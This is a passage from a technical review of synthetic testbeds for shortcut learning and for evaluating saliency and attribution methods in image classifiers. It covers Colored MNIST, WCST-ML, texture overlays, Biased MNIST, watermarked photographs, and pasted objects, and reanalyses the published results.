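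The evidence covers only two methods and a few example maps. In SMERF, which scores maps numerically, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation were both among the weakest methods, even for simple rules. This supports Yona and Greenfeld's view that there is little reason to prefer one to the other, but not their impression that both are accurate.

Yona and Greenfeld's test also can't show which part of the network affects the map, because a fully random network differs from a trained one in every layer. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that some methods with modified backpropagation produce the same map regardless of the weights in the higher layers. Such a method could still pass their test if the lower layers had changed in training. A stricter test would use two networks with the same lower layers and train only their higher layers to use different cues in the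 same images.

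## What do testbeds with colour, shape and texture show?

### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues label digits as low or high, then flip a quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label correctly at most 75% of the time. They colour each digit according to the resulting label, then flip the colour at a different rate in each dataset to control how often it matches the label.

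Because the two flips are independent, their rates also determine how often the cues agree. In the first training set, both cues are right on 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of images and both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%, so they agree on 65%.

| | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Colour right | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cues agree | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
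| Correlation, whole dataset | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Correlation within each class | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. If the two training sets are the same size, colour predicts the label correctly on 85% of their images, and no rule using colour and shape does better. The extra 2.4 points presumably come from memorising training images.

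The test score shows roughly how often the network followed each cue. Both cues indicate the correct label on 7.5% of test images, only colour does on 2.5%, and only shape does on 67.5%. A network that reads both cues correctly, and follows shape on a fraction q of the conflict examples and colour on the rest, scores 0.10 + 0.65q. A score of 17.1% gives q of about 0.11, so the network followed colour on about 89% of conflict examples.

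Arjovsky and colleagues also tested invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method designed to find a rule that works equally well in every training set. Only colour's match rate differs between the two training sets, so IRM can in principle identify colour as the unstable cue. IRM scored 66.9% on the test set, which gives a q of about 0.88. A network trained on greyscale digits scored 73.0%, close to the cap.

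Colored MNIST varies colour's predictiveness, and the between-cue correlation changes with it. Signal strength and decodability stay fixed but differ greatly between the two cues. The images have two colour channels of 14 × 14 pixels, so a network can read colour by subtracting the sum of one channel from the sum of the other, whereas telling low digits from high ones takes more computation. Colour was both the easier cue and the more predictive one, and following it was the best rule for the training data, so the ordinary network's result isn't evidence of a bias towards colour. To test for a bias, the builder could set colour's flip rate to 0.25, which would make the cues equally predictive.

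Swapping the roles of the cues is also useful. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions in which colour has the stable relation to the label and the digit doesn't. The predicted failure of IRM was easier to see in these versions, so a method that succeeds with one assignment of roles may fail with the other.

*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) uses the name "Colored MNIST" for a quite different dataset. It has ten classes and ten colours, and the colour conflicts with the digit on only 0.5% to 5% of the training images. Accuracies on the two datasets aren't comparable, because they have different numbers of classes and colour is the more predictive cue only in the first.

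### Four perfect duplicates

Scimeca and colleagues removed the difference in predictiveness. They call their design WCST-ML, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people change the rule by which they sort cards. A dataset has K cues, each with L values. The training set contains only the diagonal, on which every cue has the same value as the label. The test sets contain all L^K combinations, and each set takes its labels from a different cue. The unbiased accuracy for cue k is the network's average accuracy over all combinations when cue k defines the label:

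acc_k = (1/L^K) × Σ Pr(output = value of cue k).

They prove that acc_k is 1 exactly when the network follows cue k on every combination. The network's unbiased accuracy for every other cue is then 1/L, because each of those cues has the same value as cue k in one out of every L combinations.

The main dataset is a coloured version of DSprites, with 64 × 64 pixel images of simple shapes on a black background. The four cues are colour, shape, scale and orientation, each with three values. The training set contains three of the 81 possible combinations. The object's position varies at random, so it carries no information about the label.

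Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, ten times each. Unbiased accuracy for colour was close to 100% in all three architectures. Unbiased accuracy for each of the other cues was 33.3% in the fully connected network and the transformer, as the proposition requires. The ResNet made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the cues, scale became dominant.

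To explain this order, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise each cue's labels with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest size they tried. They connect this to a theoretical result that randomly chosen parameters are exponentially less likely to produce a complex function than a simple one. The order of these sizes matches the ResNet's preferences, but four cues are a small sample, and the theory concerns randomly chosen parameters rather than trained ones.

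The parameters from which training starts also affect which cue a network follows. Scimeca and colleagues took networks that already followed a particular cue, disturbed their parameters and retrained them on the diagonal. Networks that followed colour still did so after large disturbances. Networks that followed another cue kept to it after small disturbances but moved towards colour after larger ones. A test of a pretrained network may therefore partly measure a preference the network had before it was trained on the testbed.

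WCST-ML sets predictiveness and correlation to their maximum for every cue, but doesn't match the cues' strength or decodability. Its ranking therefore applies only to particular renderings of the cues. Its colours, for example, are white, red, green and blue, which are easy to tell apart. Three similar shades of red might well rank below three shapes. A dataset builder could test this by bringing the shades closer together until colour and shape need networks of similar size.

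### Faces and the cue nobody planted

Scimeca and colleagues applied the same design to UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled with age, gender and ethnicity. They divided each attribute into two classes and trained on faces for which all three agreed. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. However, none of the three cues accounted for the networks' 100% accuracy on the diagonal, and Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

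The design has a serious problem because the photographs weren't made to specification. Faces that share an age class, a gender and an ethnicity may also share hairstyles, make-up, lighting or picture quality. Any of these could duplicate the label on the diagonal, and the test sets don't control them. Scimeca and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for skin colour, but the experiment doesn't separate skin colour from the other properties that the ethnicity label covers.

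They didn't test for an unlabelled cue, and there is another possible explanation. Suppose a network gives each face the label that at least two of the three cues indicate. It is always right on the diagonal, where all three cues agree. Each cue agrees with the majority in six of the eight combinations, so each has an unbiased accuracy of 75%. This network uses only the named cues, although no single cue explains its perfect accuracy on the diagonal.

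To tell these explanations apart, the tester can count how many images in each of the eight combinations receive the network's most common answer for that combination. If nearly all do in every combination, a rule over the three named cues describes the network well. If the answers within a combination are split, either the network uses something else that varies within it or it misidentifies the named cues. Training the same architecture on all eight combinations, with one named cue as the label, shows how well it can identify that cue.

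Assigning each network to a single cue would hide this problem. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks on the diagonal of each dataset and assigned each network to the cue on which it scored highest. A network scoring 76%, 75% and 75% would get the same classification as one scoring 100%, 50% and 50%. On UTKFace, they assigned every ordinarily trained network to ethnicity. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they assigned every one to pale skin rather than oval face. Average accuracy on held-out diagonal images was only 92% for UTKFace and 86% for CelebA, so the networks made errors even where all the named cues agreed.

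Editing can add unplanned cues, just as the photographs can. Burgert and colleagues point out that the "textures" in the best-known shape-texture conflict images also carry colour and local shape, such as contours and parts of silhouettes. A network that names the texture's class may therefore be responding to texture, colour or local shape.

Flipping labels can help detect some unintended cues. In Colored MNIST, a network can't use the handwriting to predict which labels Arjovsky and colleagues flipped, so a greyscale network that reliably scored above 75% on new images would show that the files leaked the final label. Their greyscale network scored below 75%. But this check can't detect a cue that duplicates the digit itself. For example, a network could use the amount of ink to guess whether a digit is low or high and still score below 75%.

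### Textures on digits and photographs

Park and colleagues varied how often the texture in an image matched the object's class. They report two measures on conflict examples, where the texture and object classes differ. Conflict accuracy is the share of these examples on which the network predicts the object's class, and texture choice is the share on which it predicts the texture's class.

In the simplest experiment, with four shapes and four textures, a small convolutional network scored 89% on images where shape and texture matched as often as in training, and 6% on conflict examples. The same kind of network, when first trained on random textures, scored almost the same on the first set (88%) but 81% on conflict examples.

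Two further experiments used linear probes, classifiers trained here to name the object from the activations of frozen networks. One added textures to handwritten digits, and the other overlaid them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives averages over ten sets of features for the digits and seven for the photographs. These features range from raw pixels to the activations of large pretrained networks.

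| Match rate | Digits: conflict accuracy | Digits: texture choice | CIFAR-10: conflict accuracy | CIFAR-10: texture choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.589 | 0.051 | 0.569 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 0.568 | 0.090 | 0.552 | 0.099 |
| 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.174 | 0.508 | 0.183 |
| 0.75 | 0.383 | 0.313 | 0.449 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.975 | 0.114 | 0.855 |
| 1, degraded images | 0.038 | 0.796 | 0.056 | 0.773 |

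A match rate of 0.10 is chance for ten classes, so the texture carries no information in the first row. If the classifier's mistakes in that row were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, one in nine would land on the texture's class by chance. For CIFAR-10 this predicts a texture choice of 0.431/9 = 0.048, and Park and colleagues measured 0.049. These classifiers made many errors, but the texture didn't cause them by drawing answers to its own class.

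Conflict accuracy falls most between match rates of 0.75 and 1. The larger step in information explains only part of this drop, because accuracy also falls faster per bit. On CIFAR-10, it falls by 0.07 per bit between match rates of 0.10 and 0.75 and by 0.21 per bit between 0.75 and 1. For the digits, the figures are 0.12 and 0.24. At a match rate of 1, the classifier also sees no conflict examples in training, so nothing penalises it for following the texture. Park and colleagues summarise the trend with a straight line, which doesn't show the steeper drop.

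The last row of the table is for training on degraded images in which the texture still always matched the class. Degrading the images did not make the classifiers follow the object. For example, on features from a pretrained vision transformer, a classifier trained at a match rate of 0.50 and one trained on degraded images both scored about 89% on matched images, but conflict accuracy was 0.725 for the first and 0.037 for the second.

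The object defines the label in all these datasets, so the results can't separate the effect of the texture's predictiveness from that of its correlation with the object. The features are also frozen, so, as Park and colleagues say, the experiment shows how easily a classifier can learn a texture rule from them, not how the network that produced them was using texture.

### Stronger overlays also hide the object

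Park and colleagues repeated the frozen CIFAR-10 experiment with overlay strengths from 0.15 to 0.50. The match rate stays the same across the columns of this table, so strength varies separately from predictiveness:

| | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.35 | Strength 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict accuracy, match rate 0.10 | 0.704 | 0.622 | 0.569 | 0.520 |
| Conflict accuracy, match rate 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.517 | 0.449 | 0.383 |
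| Conflict accuracy, match rate 1 | 0.282 | 0.158 | 0.114 | 0.078 |
| Texture choice, match rate 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| Texture choice, match rate 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.249 | 0.293 | 0.343 |
| Texture choice, match rate 1 | 0.603 | 0.786 | 0.855 | 0.903 |

A higher match rate lowered conflict accuracy at every strength, so the main result doesn't depend on a particular overlay. The effect of strength is harder to interpret, because a stronger overlay also makes the object fainter. In the first row, where the texture is useless, conflict accuracy still falls by 0.184 from the weakest overlay to the strongest. Texture choice stays at about one ninth of the errors throughout, so the classifiers were failing to recognise the objects rather than switching to the texture. At a match rate of 0.75, conflict accuracy falls by only a little more, 0.238.

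Texture choice gives better evidence that strength increases reliance. At a match rate of 0.75, texture choice rises from 0.189 to 0.343 as strength increases, and random errors account for little of the rise.

### Networks trained from scratch, then fine-tuned

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on the CIFAR-10 images, first at one of the five match rates and then on "shortcut-rich" data, in which the texture was highly predictive. The figures are averages over two convolutional architectures and three runs of each:

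| Early match rate | Conflict accuracy before fine-tuning | Texture choice before fine-tuning | Conflict accuracy after one epoch | Texture choice after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.305 | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.827 |
| 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.290 | 0.017 | 0.941 |
| 0.50 | 0.154 | 0.558 | 0.006 | 0.981 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.747 | 0.002 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Before fine-tuning, these networks relied on texture much more than the frozen-feature classifiers did at the same match rate. They were also worse at recognising objects, naming the right one in only 30.5% of conflict examples even when texture was useless. The object defines the label, so its predictiveness is nominally 1, but its effective predictiveness for these networks was closer to 0.3. A texture that is right half the time is a better guide for them than the object. The results fit this reading fairly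 well, since texture choice overtakes conflict accuracy at a match rate of 0.25 and is far ahead by 0.50. When one cue is hard to read, a high texture choice therefore doesn't show that a network is biased against the more predictive cue.

A single epoch of fine-tuning removed nearly all the benefit of a low early match rate. Texture choice rose from 0.068 to 0.827 in networks trained with useless textures, and after 48 epochs every network followed the texture on every conflict example. Park and colleagues conclude that the match rate has to stay low throughout training.

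The loss was slower in their experiment with handwritten digits. After one epoch of biased fine-tuning, a small convolutional network that started with a match rate of 0.25 still had a conflict accuracy of 0.633, compared with 0.032 for one that started at 1. A small attention-based network that started at 0.25 reached 0.954. Digits are easier to recognise than the objects in CIFAR-10, so these networks may have learned a more accurate object rule before fine-tuning. The number of training steps per epoch may also differ, so the comparison doesn't show why the loss was slower.

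### Does a preference found with perfect duplicates carry over?

With perfect duplicates, a network that has learned one cue has no errors left to correct by learning the other. A few conflict examples can change this. In *Biased MNIST*, the dataset introduced by *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), the background has one of ten colours, and it matches the digit at a rate between 0.99 and 0.999. The test set assigns colours at random, so a network that uses only colour scores 10%. The table also includes ordinary training results from *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), and the number of conflict examples assumes that training uses all 60,000 MNIST training images:

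| Match rate | Conflict examples in training | Information in colour (bits) | Test accuracy, 2019 | Test accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 60 | 3.31 | 10.4% | – |
| 0.997 | 180 | 3.28 | 33.4% | 66.1% |
| 0.995 | 300 | 3.26 | 72.1% | 75.1% |
| 0.990 | 600 | 3.21 | 89.1% | 88.9% |

In the 2019 results, the network scored 100% in every row on a test set with the same match rate as the training set. Between the top and bottom rows, colour loses only 3% of its information, but the network goes from ignoring the digit to mostly following it. The tenfold increase in conflict examples is the more likely reason. The design can't confirm this because predictiveness and the number of conflict examples change together, but a builder could separate their effects by holding the match rate at 0.999 and varying the size of the training set. The two papers' results also differ by a factor of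 two at a match rate of 0.997, so results in this range depend heavily on the details of training.

Conflict examples making up 1% of the data were enough to make the digit dominant, so a result from perfect duplicates would have been a poor guide here. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Park and colleagues trained from scratch, 25% was not enough. Apart from training details, an obvious difference is how well the networks could learn the other cue.

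The preference can also weaken without disappearing. Wolnitza and Dellen's network learned the symbols once the scatter of pixels was wrong on 23% of images. It scored 87.1% on new images with the same error rate, and 96.3% when both cues were right. If it also scored 96.3% on the 77% of images where the cues agreed, it was right on about 56% of the images where they conflicted. The symbols were always right, so a network that no longer preferred the scatter would have been right on all of those images. Hermann and Lampinen's networks likewise relied more on an easy cue than on a harder, more predictive one.

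The two-digit data in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* fall between perfect and imperfect duplicates, because a few colours occur with both digits. The network was 99.9% accurate on matched images. Colour alone allows at most about 98% accuracy if the colours are evenly spread, so the network must have used shape for at least some of the images with ambiguous colours. But its accuracy was only 59.1% when the colours were random, as would be expected if it used shape mostly when the colour was ambiguous.

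Of the 32 features in this network's last hidden layer, 26 tracked colour and 4 tracked shape. The paper argues that such repetition makes the output depend more on colour. Suppose two cues are always right, but one appears in d features and the other in only one. The classifier with the widest margin between the classes gives every feature the same weight, so the repeated cue counts d times as much. Retraining only the output layer, with a penalty that discourages this extra weight on the repeated cue, raised accuracy on randomly coloured images from 59.1% to 64.9%, although 26 features still tracked colour and 4 tracked shape.

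Experiments with perfect duplicates can identify the cue that a network learns when nothing forces a choice, but they don't show how many conflict examples it takes to change that choice. In Biased MNIST, the whole change happens between match rates of 0.99 and 0.999, a range that Park and colleagues skip by stepping from 0.75 to 1. Even with added match rates such as 0.85 and 0.95, a test dataset may therefore be too coarse to show the change.

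## What do watermarks and other marks on natural photographs show?

When a dataset builder adds a watermark to photographs of cats and dogs, the content of the photographs is a second cue, and its predictiveness is unknown. The builder can measure that predictiveness by training the same kind of network on the photographs without the watermark and testing it on new unmarked photographs. The result holds only for that kind of network and training.

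A mark also hides part of the photograph, which can weaken the second cue. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, measured this for objects pasted onto photographs of places, with each object a third to half the size of the image. A network trained on the combined images classified the place correctly in 94.0% of such images and in 95.5% of the photographs without objects. All its training images had objects, so if the photographs without objects were harder to classify because they were unfamiliar, the loss from covering part of the photograph is larger than 1.5 points.

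### Frequency, opacity, size and position

The watermark that Clark and colleagues put on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats has a predictiveness of 0.8. A mark on 60% of dogs and no cats would also have a predictiveness of 0.8, because the rule "marked means dog, unmarked means cat" would be right for 60% of dogs and every cat. But the second mark would carry 0.40 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.28 for the first, because every marked image would be a dog.

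Clark and colleagues use a translucent logo with lettering, which changes a pixel of brightness x (0 for black, 1 for white) to

1 − w(1 − x),

where w is between 0.2 and 0.4 inside the mark and 1 elsewhere. At w = 0.2, black becomes 0.8 and white stays at 1, so the photograph keeps only a fifth of its contrast under the mark. The mark takes up 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%.

The formula also makes the mark easy to see on a dark photograph and invisible on a white one. If one class has darker photographs, the mark will be stronger in that class, even if it appears equally often in every class. An edge-detection filter responded to this mark more strongly on cats than on dogs, so builders should check whether the mark's strength differs between classes.

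A mark in a fixed position is easier to decode than one whose position varies, because a network can always use the same few pixels. Position also determines which part of an image shows that a mark is absent. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a watermark placed at the top of positive images and at the bottom of negative ones. A network could identify a negative image by the missing mark at the top, so an evaluation shouldn't penalise credit assigned to that area. If the mark can appear anywhere, only the whole image can show that it is absent.

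### Do networks use the watermark?

Clark and colleagues compared three versions of their 128 × 128-pixel photographs: confounded, with the 80% and 20% split; balanced, with the mark on half of each class; and unmarked. For each version, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the photographs and five sets of initial weights.

They report AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Chance is 0.5. The table gives averages for a mark in a fixed position near the top:

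| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Unmarked test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Unmarked | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The bottom right figure, 0.898, measures how well these networks tell cats from dogs using the photographs alone. If the networks' scores for cats and dogs follow normal distributions of equal width, this figure corresponds to an accuracy of about 82%. The two cues are therefore about equally predictive for this architecture, although the animals would probably be more predictive for a larger network.

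The top row shows that the confounded networks rely on the mark. Their score falls from 0.923 to 0.790 when the mark no longer predicts the label. The balanced networks don't show this drop, so neither the pixels the mark hides nor its mere presence can explain it. Results were similar when the mark's position varied.

This doesn't mean that the networks relied on the mark too much. On unmarked photographs, where only the animals can separate the classes, the confounded networks scored 0.863. Under the same assumption about scores, a network that tells the animals apart this well and gives the mark its ideal weight would score 0.928 on the confounded test and 0.787 on the balanced one. The actual scores are within 0.005 of both. However, the confounded networks learned to tell the animals apart slightly less well than networks trained without marks.

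AUROC can miss some effects of a mark because it depends only on how a network ranks images. If removing the mark from every photograph lowered all the "dog" scores equally, AUROC would stay the same even if the network now classified most dogs as cats. Testers should therefore also report accuracy and the change in each image's score.

### A box whose position indicates the class

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a much smaller mark to CIFAR-10 photographs, a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depends on the class. They varied the share of training images with a box. When present, the box always indicates the correct class, so these data have no conflict examples. If 60% of images have a box and the rest are classified at chance, the box's predictiveness is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. To classify the other 40% better than chance, the network has to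 learn the photographs' content too.

They tested each network on images with the correct box, without a box, with a randomly placed box, and with the correct box on a different photograph. The published accuracies are for networks that they had already tried to correct by further training (fine-tuning) on 2,500 photographs without boxes. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate with a method of their own:

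| Images with a box in original training | Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Random box | Different photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ordinary | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| 60% | Their method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| 90% | Ordinary | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| 90% | Their method | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |

In the last column, the correct answer is the class that the box indicates, so high accuracy means that the network follows the box.

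Removing the box understates how much the ordinarily fine-tuned networks rely on it. In the first row, accuracy falls from 98.7% to 75.8% when the box is removed, but to 17.5% when the box is in a random position. The network therefore usually classifies by the box, even when it could have recognised the photograph. It behaves much like the backup model described earlier, with the photograph as the backup. When every original training image had a box, the networks learned nothing usable from the photographs themselves.

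The paper is mainly about whether the error stays low along a straight line between the parameters of two networks. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks without such a low-error line between them must use different cues. Their fine-tuning method therefore moves a network away from parameters that such a line connects to the original, and also makes its average activations for each class similar with and without boxes. This nearly removed the reliance on boxes. It also produces pairs of networks with the same architecture, one that relies on the boxes and one that barely does, which would be useful for testing attribution methods.

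### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim's benchmark, BAM, combines ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. It has 1,000 images of each combination, so neither the object nor the scene carries information about the other. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The object network scored 9.7% on scenes without objects, and the scene network scored 9.8% on objects against a grey background, both close to chance. An attribution method should therefore assign more importance to the object in the object network than in the scene network.

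They then made the object predictive of the scene. They trained ten scene networks, pasting a dog into every image of between one and ten scene classes, always including bamboo forests. To measure reliance on the dog, they compared accuracy on bamboo forests with and without it:

| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
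| Accuracy without dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

Zhou and colleagues object that a network could recognise the scene perfectly from the background alone, in which case a saliency map that assigned no importance to the dog would be correct. They found a similar problem in the dog-and-bird dataset of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, where a network could achieve high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone.

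The accuracies above are evidence against part of this objection. When up to six classes had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points, so those networks were using it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this test but point out that it uses images unlike those in training, so the errors might come from unfamiliarity. The right-hand side of the table is evidence against that explanation. When all ten classes had dogs, every image without a dog was unfamiliar, yet removing the dog lowered accuracy by only two points.

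As the dog becomes more common, reliance stays at around 18 points up to six classes and then almost disappears. Each network was tested on only about 100 images of bamboo forests, so an accuracy near 78% has a standard error of about 4 points. The benchmark can separate networks that use the dog from those that don't, but it can't reliably rank the first six.

Among the attribution methods, Grad-CAM closely followed these changes in reliance, as did TCAV, which measures how a class's score responds to a direction in the activations that represents a concept, such as "dog". Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed and still showed the dog's edges.

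Zhou and colleagues also note that the pixels around a cut-out object reveal its outline. A network could recognise a dog by the dog-shaped gap in the bamboo, so crediting pixels just outside the dog isn't necessarily an error. A rectangular patch of fixed size would avoid this.

### Suppressor variables

Even a mark that doesn't predict the label can help a network as a suppressor, much as the background can help it correct for lighting. Suppose that a pixel on the animal has the value x₁ = y + s, where y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and s is the lighting, which varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the label. A pixel on the wall behind the animal records only the lighting, so x₂ = s. The animal pixel alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and the wall pixel alone 50%. But x₁ − x₂ = y, so the difference always gives the right label. The best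 rule therefore gives the two pixels equal and opposite weights.

The balanced watermark could work the same way. With w = 0.2, a pixel that was 0.5 before marking becomes 0.9, so a value of 0.9 could come from a light patch of fur or a grey patch under the mark. A network that detects the mark from neighbouring pixels can separate the two cases. Clark and colleagues point out that correcting this network to ignore the mark would make it worse at distinguishing cats from dogs.

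Crediting a suppressor is therefore wrong by data-level truth, but right by model-level truth if the network uses it. Clark and colleagues did not establish whether their balanced networks used the mark as a suppressor. A tester could check by adding only the parts of the mark that cover background, leaving the animal unmarked. A network that corrects for the mark should then give a different score, because it makes a correction the unmarked animal doesn't need, while one that ignores the mark should give the same score.

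### Five hypotheses about credit to the mark

Clark and colleagues then asked why attribution methods highlight watermarks. A well-known earlier case involved a photographer's watermark on photographs of horses. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP highlighted it, and took this as evidence that the network was using it. Clark and colleagues compare this explanation with four others:

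- **Informativeness:** the mark gets credit because it predicts the label. Credit should be highest in the confounded networks and, for a fixed mark, similar on marked and unmarked images, because its absence is equally informative.
- **Suppression:** the mark gets credit because the network uses it to clean up other features. Credit should also be high in the balanced networks.
- **Outliers:** the mark gets credit because it is unfamiliar. Credit should be high only in networks trained without marks.
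- **Salience:** the mark gets credit because it stands out in the image. Credit should be high on marked images regardless of training.
- **Null:** the cause is something else, or a combination of these.

They marked every test photograph and compared it with the unmarked original. Their measure, RIW, is the average credit per pixel in the marked area divided by the average credit per pixel in the whole image, ignoring signs. A value of 1 means no special emphasis on the marked area. With a mark this size, a value of 2 means the marked area gets 24% of all credit, and the maximum value is 8.3.

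They tested five attribution methods: Deconvolution (also called DeConvNet), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, which uses gradients to approximate the game-theoretic rule, and two variants of LRP. For comparison, they also treated the raw image and the output of an edge filter as if they were saliency maps. These do not depend on any network. The table shows RIW on marked images, averaged over cats and dogs:

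| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Edge filter | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Raw image | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

On unmarked images, the five methods' average RIW was between 0.98 and 1.24. Depending on the method, the mark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, and the training condition explained 8% to 31%. When only the confounded and balanced networks were compared, the training condition explained just 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main cause and that what a network has learned matters little.

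The figure of 2% to 3% understates the effect of training because it pools marked and unmarked images. If networks treat "no mark" as the default, informativeness should mostly affect credit when the mark is present. Based on the published means and standard errors for marked images alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains roughly 9% to 19% of the variation. This isn't negligible, but it is still far less than salience seems to explain.

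Salience also can't explain the differences between columns, because the test images are identical. Networks that had never seen the mark have the highest values, which fits the outlier hypothesis. Clark and colleagues say they can't completely dismiss either informativeness or outliers.

They also didn't compare the credit given to the mark with its effect on each network's output. Adding marks lowered the AUROC of the networks trained without them from 0.898 to 0.871 on the balanced test and to 0.847 on the confounded one. The mark must have changed some of these networks' scores, so some of the credit may be correct by model-level truth. Since every test photograph exists with and without the mark, a tester could check whether the mark gets the most credit in the images whose scores it changes most.

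### Is it salience or pixel values?

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with an inverted encoding, in which 0 means white and 1 means black. The pictures look the same and have the same edges, and the networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the marked area less credit when the mark was present. Integrated Gradients did too, except in the networks trained without marks, where there was no visible change. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the marked area more credit.

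The formula for Integrated Gradients suggests why. A pixel's credit is

(pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient,

where the baseline is usually an image of all zeros. A marked pixel with a value of 0.9 has a value of 0.1 after inversion, so the same average gradient gives it a ninth of the credit. Gradient SHAP also multiplies by a difference from the baseline. For these methods, "salience" is therefore a misleading name for the cause, since the mark is just as conspicuous to a viewer under either encoding.

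In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and changed the lightness of whole photographs. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The remaining photographs had a standard distribution of lightness.

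The confounded networks scored 0.968 on confounded images, 0.643 on balanced ones and 0.870 on standard ones. These scores are almost exactly what a network would get by following lightness when it is unusual and content otherwise. In the confounded data, a random animal and vehicle both have standard lightness in 25% of pairs, and lightness separates them in the other 75%, so this rule scores 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.870 = 0.968. In the balanced data, the animal is darker than the vehicle in 31.25% of pairs and equally light in 37.5%, so the rule scores about 0.3125 + 0.375 × 0.870 = 0.639.

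A dark photograph indicates an animal as reliably as a light one indicates a vehicle, so a method that measures how informative lightness is should treat darkening and lightening alike. Four of the methods instead assigned the lightness channel more importance in lightened photographs and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network was trained. As with the inverted watermarks, smaller input values were assigned less importance. The exception, deconvolution, assigned lightness slightly more importance for both changes in the confounded networks and showed no visible difference in the others.

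Yang and Kim provide a test that holds the network's output nearly constant. They pasted a dog into a scene and adjusted its pixels until adding it barely changed the network's scores. Most methods still gave the dog much more credit than the original pixels in over 80% of images. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which don't multiply by the pixel value and which Clark and colleagues did not test. (An unchanged output doesn't prove that every part of the dog is irrelevant, since the effects of different parts could cancel out.)

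Neither of these studies varied the mark's visibility while keeping everything else fixed. Zhou and colleagues did so for networks that had to use a planted feature, and only SHAP on watermarks gave consistently more credit to more visible features. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the watermark paper's title: several popular methods depend heavily on pixel values or edges, but not all do, and the network's training also matters. For planted marks, a tester can reduce the dependence on pixel values by using the unmarked photograph as the baseline. Integrated Gradients then gives credit only to pixels that the mark changed, and the total credit equals the mark's effect on the score.

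### What does an uninformative mark add?

With only the confounded dataset, a highlighted watermark could mean that the network uses the mark to predict the label, that the network corrects for the mark, or that the attribution method highlights any bright shape. The balanced dataset helps separate these explanations because its mark looks the same and is equally common overall, but doesn't predict the label. Adding the mark raised RIW for Integrated Gradients by 0.74 in the confounded networks and 0.65 in the balanced ones, and for LRP-αβ by 1.02 and 0.72. Across all five methods, the increase in the balanced networks was 71% to 88% of the increase in the confounded ones. Most of the credit that would have looked like evidence of a shortcut therefore also appears when the mark doesn't predict the label.

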